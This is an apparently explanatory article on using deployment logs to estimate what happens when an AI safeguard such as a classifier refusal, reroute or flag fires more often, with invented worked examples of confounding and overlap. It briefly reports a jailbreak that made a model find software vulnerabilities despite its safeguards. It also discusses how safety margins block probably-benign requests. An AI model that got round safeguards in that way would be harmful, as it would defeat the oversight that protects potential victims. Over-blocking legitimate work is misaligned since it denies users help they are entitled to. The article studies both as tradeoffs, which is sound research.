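# Estimating from deployment logs what happens when an AI safeguard fires more often

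## The question, the safeguard and the log

A safeguard on an AI system is an automated check that can refuse, block, reroute or flag a request or a response. It fires each time it does one of these. Companies that run large language models use several safeguards at once, many of them aimed at requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Safeguards fire rarely and mostly on extreme inputs, so a developer considering a stricter safeguard has to ask how much harm it would prevent, and how much legitimate work it would disrupt, by firing on requests that now pass.

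The available evidence is usually the deployment log, which records past requests, what the safeguard did about each one, and what happened next. Using this log to estimate the consequences of a changed policy is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions rather than associations. The problem is hard for safeguards because a stricter safeguard would act on milder requests than the current one stops, and the log contains few or no cases of the current one firing on those requests.

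Randomizing whether the safeguard fires would give a more direct answer. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, observes that testing a refusal policy this way means deliberately complying with risky prompts that the policy would otherwise refuse, and that companies building products on another firm's model have no refusal setting to vary. The first objection is weaker for a test of a stricter safeguard, because randomization would only add firings, but ordinary users would then face refusals they had done nothing to warrant.

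AI developers publish how often their safeguards fire, but none appears to have published an estimate of what happens when one of its own safeguards fires more often. The nearest match is Kireyev's study from the London School of Economics, which uses public chat logs from 15 models to estimate how much a refusal lowers the chance that the user sends another message. That is one drawback of refusing, and the study does not try to measure what the refusals prevented. Other published applications are in other fields. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) estimates the effect of deleting comments that score near a classifier's threshold, and *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) does something similar for the flags that Wikipedia's moderators see. The most complete worked example is about heat alerts in the United States. The methods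 come from biostatistics and econometrics, where the action under study is a drug or a public policy. Applying them to a safeguard means treating a firing as the action under study.

### What a firing does

In the simplest case, a safeguard that fires withholds the answer. Anthropic's guide for programmers who call its Claude models from their own software, *Refusals and fallback*, describes a classifier refusal as a normal response with a refusal marker and, usually, the policy area involved, such as "cyber" or "bio". The refusal can arrive before any output or partway through an answer.

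Other firings reroute the request to a weaker model. On Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available line, the safeguards send requests about offensive hacking to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and many biology requests to Opus 5, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The safeguards block attempts to extract the model's private reasoning instead of rerouting them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar rerouting for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, where automated monitors send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks.

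A flag for review can affect more than the flagged request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer can temporarily lose access to certain models while suspicious activity beyond a set threshold is under review. If the customer's software does not identify its individual users to OpenAI, the whole organization can lose access, including people who sent nothing suspicious.

These actions have different consequences, so "the effect of a firing" is well defined only once the developer specifies the action. A user with a harmless question may lose little if a weaker model answers it, but much more if no model does. The wording of a refusal may matter too. For one version of GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev split the refusals by length and estimated that short ones lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6.

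### Where a developer puts the cutoff

Many safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine a model's input or output. Usually the classifier produces a score, and the safeguard fires when the score reaches a cutoff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is unusually open about where the company sets this cutoff. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for nearly three weeks.

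The post sorts cybersecurity requests by how dangerous they look. Some are clearly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which a defender might make as readily as an attacker. The classifiers block both. They also block a "safety margin", Anthropic's term for requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing the extra blocks would frustrate users.

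Anthropic gives two reasons for a wider margin. It lets fewer harmful requests past the classifier, and it protects against many jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow, so they take a user only slightly past the boundary, to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says the Amazon technique was a narrow jailbreak of this kind.

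The company nevertheless responded by training a stricter classifier, which is a real example of a developer making a safeguard fire more often. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but the post gives no figure for this increase. The 99% figure doesn't measure harm prevented, and blocking the technique on Fable 5 seems to have denied attackers little, because Anthropic's own tests had shown that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

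A stricter safeguard does not necessarily fire more often overall. In September 2026, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, citing the model's greater hacking ability. Yet Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards, because the company had retrained the classifier and decided to permit searches for vulnerabilities. Lowering a cutoff adds firings on inputs that score just below the old cutoff, whereas replacing the classifier can add firings on some inputs and remove them on others, so the two changes raise different questions for anyone working from a log.

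### What a row of the log has to hold

For each request, a usable log records the features of the request, the classifier's score, the decision, the version of the safeguard and the outcome.

The features should include everything that could have influenced the firing, not only the user's latest message. Anthropic's classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so a document someone else wrote can trigger one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that the company is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards. At OpenAI, a run of risky-looking requests can bring additional checks on every later request from the account for a while, whatever its subject. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company can also make the refusal boundary of the model GPT-6 Astra itself more conservative for users flagged as potentially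 high risk. If the log holds only the text of messages, two identical messages will seem to have had the same chance of a firing even when their chances were very different.

Every row should include the classifier's score, even when the safeguard didn't fire, because a yes or no doesn't show how close the request came to triggering it. Outside companies may not have access to the score. The sample responses in Anthropic's guide for programmers show the policy area and each model that tried the request, but no classifier score. The developer can store the score because it runs the classifier.

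The safeguard's decision is easy to record incorrectly. After a conversation has fallen back to a weaker model, Anthropic can send its later requests straight to that model for about an hour. The weaker model answers those requests even though the safeguard hasn't fired on them, so an analyst who inferred firings from the name of the answering model would count too many. When the main model declines in its own words, the log may contain no marker, and someone has to label the text. Kireyev used a language model to do this and compared its labels with those of a second model; the two agreed on 89% of the responses that both had labelled.

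The safeguard's version matters because developers change their safeguards often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. A question about a lab result could have had a high chance of triggering the safeguard in July and a low chance a month later. The date alone doesn't show which classifier was in use, because the update reached Anthropic's own products before those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

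The outcome is whatever the developer wants to prevent or is worried about causing, such as misuse, an abandoned task or a cancelled subscription. It is often the most poorly recorded entry in the row, because a log may show that a user left but seldom shows what the user did next.

### Why fired and unfired requests do not compare

The obvious analysis, comparing the average outcome of requests on which the safeguard fired with that of the rest, is flawed. We need some notation to explain why.

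Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to find the bug that keeps crashing a network service. Let Y = 1 if the user fixes the bug that day and 0 otherwise. Let A = 1 if the safeguard fires and hands the request to a weaker model, and A = 0 if Fable 5 answers. The request has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the safeguard fires and Y(0) if it doesn't. The effect of the firing on this request is Y(1) − Y(0), which we can't observe because we see only one of the two outcomes. At best, we can use the log to estimate an average of such effects over many requests.

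The obvious analysis computes E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0], where E stands for an average and the bar means "among requests with". Adding and subtracting the same term splits this difference into two parts:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + ( E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0] )

The first part is the average effect of firing on the requests where the safeguard fired. The part in brackets is the difference that would have existed between the two groups even if the safeguard had never fired. For a safeguard, this difference is large by design, because the classifier is built to pick out requests that were riskier to begin with.

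This is confounding, which occurs when something influences both the chance of a firing and the outcome. A would-be attacker is more likely than a student to set off a cyber classifier and to misuse whatever comes back. Kireyev found that users of the open model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. Adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompt reduced the gap to 3 points, with a margin of error that included zero. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies, so the raw comparison exaggerated the effect of refusals. The bias can also run in the opposite direction. In one set of GPT-4o-mini conversations, refusals were associated with a 2-point increase in the chance of another message before adjustment and a decrease of about 5 points after it, though the adjusted estimate was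 also compatible with no effect.

Rerouting also makes logged scores harder to compare. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies logs in which users pick their own model, and shows that comparing logged scores is misleading when the same user traits affect both the choice of model and the rating of its answer. For example, a reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate it generously. When a classifier chooses the model instead, it sends the weaker model suspicious security questions, which are often difficult, so that model's scores will make it look worse than it is.

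The remedy is to compare requests where the safeguard fired with requests that have the same features X but where it didn't. This works only if X includes everything that affects both whether the safeguard fires and the outcome. This condition is usually called "no unobserved confounding", and we cannot confirm it from the log. If the log omits important traits of the user, more rows do not help. Jin and Syrgkanis obtain a valid comparison of models by combining a small randomized experiment with reruns of the models on stored prompts. They use the large log only to make the estimates more precise.

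Comparing like with like also requires similar requests where the safeguard fired and where it did not. The propensity score, written π(x), is the probability that the safeguard fires on a request with features x, given the information available just before the decision. In Kireyev's data, one prompt asking for an invented episode of a children's cartoon with a hypnosis plot appears word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused nine times and complied once, a raw share of 0.9. (Propensity scores are normally estimates, and Kireyev's statistical model, which pools similar prompts, put the propensity at only 0.5 to 0.56 for the two copies that the study traces.) Language models choose their words partly at random, so chance helped determine which users were refused, and the log contains a small natural experiment. A classifier that always gives the same input the same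 score doesn't create this random variation.

Overlap, or positivity, is the condition that π(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of request. It came close to failing for Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of the risky prompts in Kireyev's sample. Nearly half of those prompts had estimated propensities above 0.9, which left few answered prompts to compare them with. The estimated effect of a refusal was a drop of 24.5 points on the full sample and 18.0 once Kireyev excluded conversations with propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9. The full-sample estimate was too imprecise for the main results. A production safeguard usually has the opposite problem, with propensities near 0 on most of its traffic.

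### A running example

The following log is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. It holds 1,000,000 requests in four risk bands, and within each band the safeguard fires at random.

| Risk band | Requests | Probability of firing (π) | Firings | Requests without a firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980,000 | 0 | 0 | 980,000 |
| Elevated | 15,000 | 0.02 | 300 | 14,700 |
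| Borderline | 4,000 | 0.30 | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| Extreme | 1,000 | 0.95 | 950 | 50 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.00245 | 2,450 | 997,550 |

The safeguard fires on about one request in 400. The extreme band supplies 39% of the firings from 0.1% of the traffic.

Confounding can make a useless safeguard look harmful. Suppose that every user who meets a refusal finds the same material elsewhere, so the safeguard has no effect on whether users go on to misuse it. Suppose also that the rate of misuse is 0.1% in the ordinary band, 1% in the elevated band, 10% in the borderline band and 50% in the extreme band, with or without a firing. The 2,450 firings then include 3 + 120 + 475 = 598 cases of misuse, a rate of 24.4%. The other 997,550 requests include 980 + 147 + 280 + 25 = 1,432 cases, or 0.14%. Misuse is therefore about 170 times as common after a firing as without one, which wrongly suggests that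 refusals provoke it. Within each band that has firings, the two rates are equal, so comparing them gives the true effect of zero.

Overlap is a separate problem, and comparing within bands does not cure it. Suppose the developer wants to know what would happen if the safeguard fired on everything, and takes as the outcome whether the user gives up on the task. The average of Y(1) over all traffic is a weighted sum of the averages in the four bands:

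E[Y(1)] = 0.98 × E[Y(1) | ordinary] + 0.015 × E[Y(1) | elevated] + 0.004 × E[Y(1) | borderline] + 0.001 × E[Y(1) | extreme]

We can estimate the last three averages from the log, but not the first, because the safeguard has never fired on an ordinary request. People who ask for a recipe and get a refusal might rephrase, or they might all leave. Their rate of giving up could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall average could lie anywhere in a range 98 percentage points wide. A longer log wouldn't narrow that range, since even one ten times as long would hold 9,800,000 ordinary requests and still no firings among them.

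The log contains both fired and unfired requests only for the 20,000 requests in the upper three risk bands, and in the extreme band the safeguard did not fire on just 50 of them. A regression model fitted to these three bands would still produce an estimate for the ordinary band by extending their trend, but the estimate would depend almost entirely on the shape of curve the analyst chose. Someone who asks for exploit code may half expect a refusal, so their reaction is poor evidence of how someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet would react.

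## Deciding which change to evaluate

"Fire more often" can mean several things, and a developer has to settle on one before estimating anything. To make the phrase precise, we replace π(x), the current probability of firing on a request with features x, with a new probability q(x). Statisticians call this replacement an intervention. Write μ₁(x) for the average outcome of requests with features x if the safeguard fires, and μ₀(x) for their average outcome if it doesn't. The average outcome under the new policy is then

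E[ q(X) × μ₁(X) + (1 − q(X)) × μ₀(X) ]

The same log can have plenty of data for evaluating one choice of q and be useless for another, because the formula uses μ₁ wherever q is above 0 and μ₀ wherever q is below 1.

*Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes static, dynamic and stochastic interventions. A static intervention treats every case alike. A dynamic intervention chooses the treatment based on the features of the case. A stochastic intervention leaves the treatment partly to chance and changes only its probability, which can also depend on the features. Statisticians developed these ideas for medicines and social programmes, so the right-hand column of this table is a translation to AI safeguards.

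| Change | New probability of firing, q | Matching product decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on everything | 1 | Withdrawing a model or closing a feature |
| Lower the cutoff | 1 if the score reaches the new cutoff, otherwise 0 | Editing the cutoff of an existing classifier |
| Multiply the odds by δ | δπ / (δπ + 1 − π) | Making a partly random decision stricter across the board, such as a human reviewer's or a model's own refusal |
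| Multiply the probability by k | kπ | Raising the rate of random spot checks |
| Shift the score | Depends on the score the request would otherwise have had | Adding a penalty to the scores of certain accounts |

Firing on every request is rarely a serious proposal, although Anthropic's temporary withdrawal of Fable 5 came close. This option matters mainly because it is part of the most common quantity in causal inference, the average treatment effect E[Y(1) − Y(0)], which compares treating everyone with treating no one. That effect cannot be estimated from the log in the running example, because the safeguard never fired on ordinary requests.

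Most developers are probably thinking of lowering a cutoff. The safeguard would then always fire on inputs that score between the new cutoff and the old one. It never fired on those inputs before, so the log can't show what happens when it does. Analysts therefore tend to compare inputs just above and just below the old cutoff. This gives a marginal policy effect, which is the change in outcomes per additional firing when the cutoff moves down slightly.

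### Multiplying a probability or shifting a score

Multiplying the probability of firing is easy to explain. For example, a developer that sends a random 5% of some kind of traffic to human reviewers could double the share to 10%. *Causal survival analysis under competing risks using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2022) describes both this approach, in which the multiplier is a risk ratio, and multiplying the odds. But probabilities can't exceed 1, and tripling the extreme band's 0.95 would give 2.85, so the largest usable multiplier depends on the probabilities in the log. Bonvini and colleagues give this as a reason for working with odds.

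One way around the ceiling is to multiply the probability of *not* acting by a number between 0 and 1. Wen, Marcus and Young (2021), in *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process*, did this for a drug that prevents HIV infection, and only for patients with a measured sign of raised risk. In the borderline band, a factor of 0.5 would make the safeguard fire on a random half of the requests that now pass, raising the probability of firing from 0.30 to 0.65. They think this version may be easier to explain to colleagues outside statistics than an odds ratio with no upper limit. But the same factor would raise the probability for ordinary requests from 0 to 0.5, adding 490,000 firings of a kind that never appears in the log. Restricting the change to requests that show some sign of risk helps only if the old safeguard sometimes fired on them.

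Shifting the score is a modified treatment policy. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an intervention that depends on the treatment a case would otherwise have received. In one of the paper's examples, every lung operation that would have lasted more than an hour is shortened by 15 minutes. For a safeguard, the "treatment" is the classifier's score.

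If the safeguard only compares the score with a single cutoff, adding 0.1 to every score has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by 0.1. The two changes differ when the score selects among several actions, such as flagging, rerouting and blocking, or when the developer raises only some users' scores. OpenAI's stricter refusal boundary for some flagged users resembles the second case.

To evaluate a shift from a log, an analyst needs requests that have the same features and actually received the shifted score. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a uniform shift must run out of such requests at one end of the score range, and they recommend shifting scores only where comparable requests exist. If a classifier always gives the same input the same score, two requests with different scores must differ in something the classifier examined, and that difference may affect the outcome too.

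### Kennedy's odds multiplier

Kennedy (2018), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, proposed multiplying the odds of treatment by a fixed number δ. The odds of a firing are π / (1 − π), so a probability of 0.25 corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. Setting the new odds to δ times the old ones and solving for the new probability gives

q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

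A δ above 1 makes firings more likely, a δ below 1 makes them less likely, and δ = 1 changes nothing. In Kennedy's examples, δ = 1.5 raises a probability of 5% to 7.3%, 25% to 33% and 50% to 60%. The formula always gives a probability between 0 and 1. Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 stay the same, because the numerator is 0 when π = 0 and the formula reduces to δ/δ = 1 when π = 1.

This is how the running example changes when δ = 3:

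| Risk band | Requests | Old probability | New probability | Old firings | New firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elevated | 15,000 | 0.02 | 0.058 | 300 | 865 |
| Borderline | 4,000 | 0.30 | 0.5625 | 1,200 | 2,250 |
| Extreme | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.983 | 950 | 983 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.00245 | 0.0041 | 2,450 | 4,098 |

The odds triple wherever a firing was possible but not certain, yet firings rise by only 67%. When the probability of a firing is small, as in the elevated band, tripling the odds nearly triples it. In the extreme band, the probability is already so close to 1 that it can barely increase.

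Wu, Weinberger and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the causal effects of a stochastic intervention in time series data*, applied the multiplier to heat alerts in Los Angeles County. Multiplying the odds of an alert by 10 on every warm-season day from 2006 to 2016 would have raised the number of alerts from 56 to 128. Wu and colleagues sometimes describe this as multiplying the probability "by an odds ratio", which is easy to misread as a tenfold increase in alerts. A developer who reports results for a given δ should therefore also report the expected number of firings.

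The closest match among product decisions is one that remains partly random even when we know everything in the log. Schmidt and Wikle (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects*, give the example of new guidelines for physicians, which can change the odds of treatment across a population while individual decisions still vary with clinical judgment and patients' preferences. New instructions to a developer's human reviewers might work similarly.

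A model's own refusals are a neater but idealized case. Suppose a language model draws its first word from a set of weighted options, and that word determines whether it refuses. Multiplying the weight of every refusing option by 3 then triples the odds of a refusal on every prompt. But developers who want more refusals would normally retrain the model, which is unlikely to change the odds by the same factor on every prompt.

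When a classifier has a fixed cutoff and its score is among the features, every probability of firing is exactly 0 or 1, so no value of the odds multiplier δ changes it.

Schmidt and Wikle also introduce a "power tilt", which raises the odds to a power instead of multiplying them. Powers below 1 pull every probability towards one half. In the running example, a power of 0.5 would increase firings to about 4,271, slightly more than tripling the odds would, but lower the probability of firing in the extreme band from 0.95 to 0.81. The safeguard would then let through more of the worst requests, which few developers would want. The total number of firings therefore describes a change poorly unless we also know how the firings are distributed across the bands.

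### The weak overlap assumption

Wu and colleagues replace ordinary overlap with a milder condition, the weak overlap assumption, which concerns the old policy and the proposed change together. There must be a fixed number γ such that, for every kind of request,

q ≤ γπ and 1 − q ≤ γ(1 − π)

Under the new policy, the safeguard is at most γ times as likely to fire as it was in the log, and at most γ times as likely not to fire. So if it never took one of these actions on some kind of request in the log, it must never take that action on such requests under the new policy.

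The odds multiplier always meets this condition. The proof takes two lines. Let D = δπ + 1 − π.

1. Kennedy's formula gives q = (δ/D)π and 1 − q = (1/D)(1 − π).
2. D is a weighted average of δ and 1, so it is at least as large as the smaller of them, and neither δ/D nor 1/D can exceed the larger of δ and 1/δ.

So γ can be the larger of δ and 1/δ. (Wu and colleagues print the bound as the larger of 1 and δ. This is correct for a stricter safeguard, but when δ is below 1, a non-firing can become up to 1/δ times as likely.)

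Many estimators weight each logged request by the new probability of what the safeguard did, divided by the old probability, so the bound γ limits how much any one request can count. At δ = 3, each firing in the elevated band counts about 2.9 times. To estimate what would happen if the safeguard fired on every request, each of those firings would have to count 50 times, so 300 firings would represent 15,000 requests.

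Lowering a fixed cutoff fails the test, because the safeguard goes from never firing to always firing on inputs between the two cutoffs. Some interventions closely related to Kennedy's are not guaranteed to pass either. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2026) builds on his method for sequences of unstructured data and has to assume a bound of this kind.

The weak overlap assumption is easy to confuse with "limited overlap", which describes a problem in the data. Liao, Henneman and Zigler (2019), in *Posterior Predictive Treatment Assignment Methods for Causal Inference*, use "limited overlap" for settings where overlap fails or nearly fails. A log can have severely limited overlap and still satisfy the weak overlap assumption for a suitable change. In the running example, the safeguard never fired on an ordinary request, but the assumption holds at δ = 3 with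 γ = 3.

Schmidt and Wikle use a third term, "weak positivity", for a requirement without the fixed bound. It rules out changes that add actions whose old probability was exactly 0, but it would allow the probability of firing to rise from one in a million to one in two. No estimate of that change from a log of ordinary size would be very reliable.

The odds multiplier passes the test because it doesn't change the hardest cases. The firing probability in the ordinary band stays at 0 however large δ becomes. In the limit, the safeguard fires on every request that had any chance of a firing, which is 20,000 of the million. An estimate for δ = 3 can therefore be sound and still provide no information about how a stricter safeguard would affect people asking for recipes.

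### Changing the population instead

Another response to limited overlap is to keep the simple comparison between firing and not firing but make it for fewer requests. The crudest way is trimming, which discards cases whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1. In 2009, Crump and colleagues proposed choosing the range of scores to keep so that the estimate is as precise as possible. Kireyev used a simpler form of trimming, excluding conversations with propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the running example, those limits would leave only the 4,000 borderline requests.

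Trimming makes the result harder to interpret. Liao and colleagues object that the group that gives the most precise estimate may not match any population of practical interest. Bonvini and colleagues add that the group depends on estimated propensities, so another sample or another model of the safeguard would define a different group. Using the true propensities would give the group a single definition, but the sharp cutoff between included and excluded cases makes the group's average difficult to estimate with flexible methods.

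Overlap weights avoid the sharp boundary. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2014), weight each kind of case by π(1 − π), where π is the probability that the safeguard fires. The weight is largest when π is one half and falls smoothly to 0 at either end. A request on which the safeguard fired receives the weight 1 − π, and a request on which it did not fire receives π, so no single request can dominate the estimate. The result is the average effect in the "overlap population", the cases in which the safeguard could plausibly have either fired or not fired.

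There are good reasons to study this population. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) notes that in medicine this population may consist of patients on whose treatment clinicians have no clear consensus, and for whom research is most needed. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (2026) describes people who could have received either treatment as the most informative for treatment decisions. The argument seems at least as strong for safeguards. The hard decisions concern ambiguous requests, such as searches for software vulnerabilities. A developer does not need a study to decide whether to block a working exploit or answer a question about spreadsheets.

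The argument assumes that requests that are borderline for the safeguard are also borderline in substance. A poorly trained classifier may be uncertain about harmless chemistry homework and confidently pass something dangerous, in which case overlap weights would concentrate on the homework.

Trimming and overlap weights are also related to the odds multiplier. Bonvini and colleagues show that trimming gives the same comparison as an intervention on the whole population that changes treatment only where propensities are moderate. Zhou and Opacic (2022), in *Marginal Interventional Effects*, found a similar link for overlap weights. They divide the change in the average outcome by the change in the share of cases treated, which for a safeguard gives the effect per additional firing. For a very small increase in the odds, this figure equals the overlap-weighted effect. This is because the derivative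 of Kennedy's formula at δ = 1 is π(1 − π), the overlap weight, so a slight increase in δ adds firings to each kind of request in proportion to that weight.

For larger changes, the two figures diverge. Suppose a firing makes users more likely to give up on the task, by 40 percentage points in the elevated band, 20 in the borderline band and 5 in the extreme band, where users half expect to be refused. These effects are invented, like the rest of the example.

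| | Effect of a firing (points) | Share of existing firings | Share of overlap weight | Share of firings added at δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated | 40 | 12% | 25% | 34% |
| Borderline | 20 | 49% | 71% | 64% |
| Extreme | 5 | 39% | 4% | 2% |
| Average effect (points) | | 16.6 | 24.4 | 26.6 |

Tripling the odds of firing would add 1,648 firings and about 438 abandoned tasks. A developer who assumed that new firings would resemble existing ones would predict only 274 more abandoned tasks, because 39% of existing firings are on extreme requests, where a refusal changes little.

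In the table, the average effect under overlap weights differs by almost 8 points from the average effect on the cases already treated, even though the safeguard rarely fires. *A framework for causal inference* (2020) notes that the two should be close when treatment is rare and its effect varies, but this rule works when treatment is unlikely for every case. This safeguard is nearly certain to fire in one small band, and overlap weights almost ignore that band.

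### Descriptive or prescriptive?

The main objection to incremental effects is that they depend on the old policy. Kennedy concedes this and calls them "more descriptive than prescriptive". A curve of outcomes against δ describes what happens as treatment gradually becomes more or less common, but it is typically less useful for recommending whom to treat.

The objection is a serious one for safeguards, because tripling the odds of firing (δ = 3) means something different each time the developer retrains the classifier. After Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier, δ = 3 would have added firings to a different set of biology questions than it would have in July. A single δ also preserves the ratio of the odds between any two requests. If the odds of firing were twice as high for a nurse's request as for a would-be poisoner's, they will still be twice as high under the stricter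 safeguard. Developers can set a cutoff directly, but they usually can't set δ that way.

Kennedy replies that changes in practice are often gradual, as when judges become slightly more lenient, so a small shift in the odds of treatment may resemble such a change better than treating everyone does. This argument is weaker for classifiers than for judges, because a software update can change a safeguard's behaviour abruptly and unevenly, as Anthropic's changes for Fable 5.1 did. Kennedy also replies that the curve can be useful for analysis even if nobody would implement the policies along it.

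The multiplier δ can vary from request to request. Kennedy shows that wherever π lies strictly between 0 and 1, any new probability q\* corresponds to some multiplier, namely the new odds divided by the old ones. Suppose a candidate safeguard would fire on 10% of elevated requests, 30% of borderline ones and 99% of extreme ones. The multipliers are then about 5.4, 1 and 5.2. The developer can find these probabilities through shadow deployment, running the candidate on live traffic without acting on its decisions, and so evaluate a safeguard that could actually be launched. However, the proof for a single δ no longer covers every case. If the candidate fires on requests the old safeguard always passed, there is no finite multiplier for those requests and the weak overlap assumption fails.

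Later work offers other ways to choose between changes. *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Incremental Effects* (2022) estimates how the effect of changing the odds varies with the features of a case, which could help a developer identify the users a stricter safeguard would harm. Zhou and Opacic use their effect per additional treatment to compare ways of expanding a programme when money is short, such as a college subsidy for everyone and aid for poorer students, which may reach people who benefit by different amounts. Similarly, a developer willing to accept 1,000 more firings could compare adding them in the elevated band with adding them in the borderline one. With the invented effects above, the first choice would cause 400 additional abandoned tasks and the second 200, and the developer would then have to compare how much misuse each prevented.

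In *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023) let δ vary with the features of each case and search for the version that gives the best average outcome, if necessary under a limit on the number of treatments or a fairness requirement. Their method recommends a policy and still does not require ordinary overlap. They prove that it works in large samples under fairly strong conditions, but leave open how far a policy learned under such constraints might fall short of the best one.

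Their method has the same restriction as Kennedy's, which is that no multiplier, fixed or varying, can raise a probability of 0. If the old safeguard never fired on a certain kind of request, the learned policy will never fire on it either, even if doing so would prevent serious harm. A developer considering a safety margin wide enough that the safeguard would fire on ordinary traffic would need evidence from outside the log.

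## Checking whether the log can answer

Kennedy's odds multiplier leaves firing probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged, so it produces an estimate from almost any log, even one with no evidence about a stricter safeguard. This is convenient when only some requests have a probability of 0 or 1. But with many automated safeguards, every request has a probability of 0 or 1, which makes the estimate meaningless.

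### A safeguard that leaves nothing to chance

Suppose a classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the safeguard fires whenever the score is at least 0.8. Given the score, the probability of firing is then either 0 or 1. Kennedy's formula leaves those probabilities unchanged for every δ, so the "stricter" policy is identical to the old one and the estimated effect is zero by construction. A plot of the effect against δ would be a flat line with no margin of error. Someone who didn't know how the safeguard worked might conclude that firing more often makes no difference to users, even though the analysis never tested a policy that fires more often.

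The line may not be flat if the analyst estimates the propensities with a model that smooths over the jump at the cutoff. Such a model might give a request scoring 0.79 a 30% chance of triggering the safeguard, although the safeguard never fires at that score. The analysis then uses requests just above the cutoff as stand-ins for requests just below it. Comparisons around a cutoff rely on a similar idea, but they require the analyst to choose and defend how far from the cutoff to look, whereas here the smoothing sets that distance without the analyst choosing it.

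Researchers who work on recommender systems know this problem from off-policy evaluation, which uses one policy's log to estimate how another policy would perform. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) explains that a log has no information about the results of actions that the policy that produced it never chose. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that the resulting error is bias rather than noise, so a longer log doesn't remove it.

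*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions a philosophical worry that if a person could never have received a treatment, it is unclear what their outcome under it would mean. This worry mostly doesn't apply to safeguards. A developer can make a safeguard fire on any request by changing a number, so the outcome is meaningful even though the log doesn't contain it.

Heat alerts are different because people decide whether to issue them. The National Weather Service (2017) lets forecasters in its eastern region use their judgment to issue warnings and advisories for conditions that fall short of the official criteria. Wu and colleagues note that the criteria also vary between local offices. One of two equally hot days may therefore get an alert while the other doesn't, which lets an analyst compare them. But judgment can also introduce confounding. A power cut that disables air conditioning,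 for example, could lead a forecaster to issue an alert and also affect deaths, and it won't appear in the weather record.

### Overlap that appears when the score is missing

An analyst who sees propensities of 0 and 1 everywhere may be tempted to drop the score from the features. Overlap then seems to return, but so does confounding. Here is an invented example with 10,000 requests about network security, in which a firing halves the rate of misuse:

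| | Score below the cutoff | Score at or above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Firings | 0 | 2,000 |
| Misuse if the safeguard does not fire | 2% | 40% |
| Misuse if the safeguard fires | 1% | 20% |

The log shows only that misuse followed 2% of the 8,000 requests without a firing and 20% of the 2,000 with one, a total of 160 + 400 = 560 cases. Without the score, all 10,000 requests look alike and each seems to have had a 0.2 chance of a firing, which would be excellent overlap. But firings appear to cause misuse, because it is ten times as common after a firing as without one.

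With δ = 3, the probability of firing rises from 0.2 to 0.43. The analysis without the score predicts that misuse would rise from 560 cases to 971, even though it has good overlap. The analysis with the score predicts no change. In fact, the 2,286 extra firings would all fall on requests below the cutoff, where they would prevent about 23 cases and leave 537.

*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, by D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), describes the general conflict. Adding features makes it more plausible that the analyst has accounted for all the confounding, but it also makes treatment easier to predict, which weakens overlap. They prove that if every propensity lies between η and 1 − η, no classifier can predict treatment with accuracy above 1 − η. An automated safeguard is the extreme case, because its own classifier predicts every firing perfectly. Deleting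 the score column may not hide this, because the classifier computes the score from the request and a flexible model with access to the full text could largely reconstruct it.

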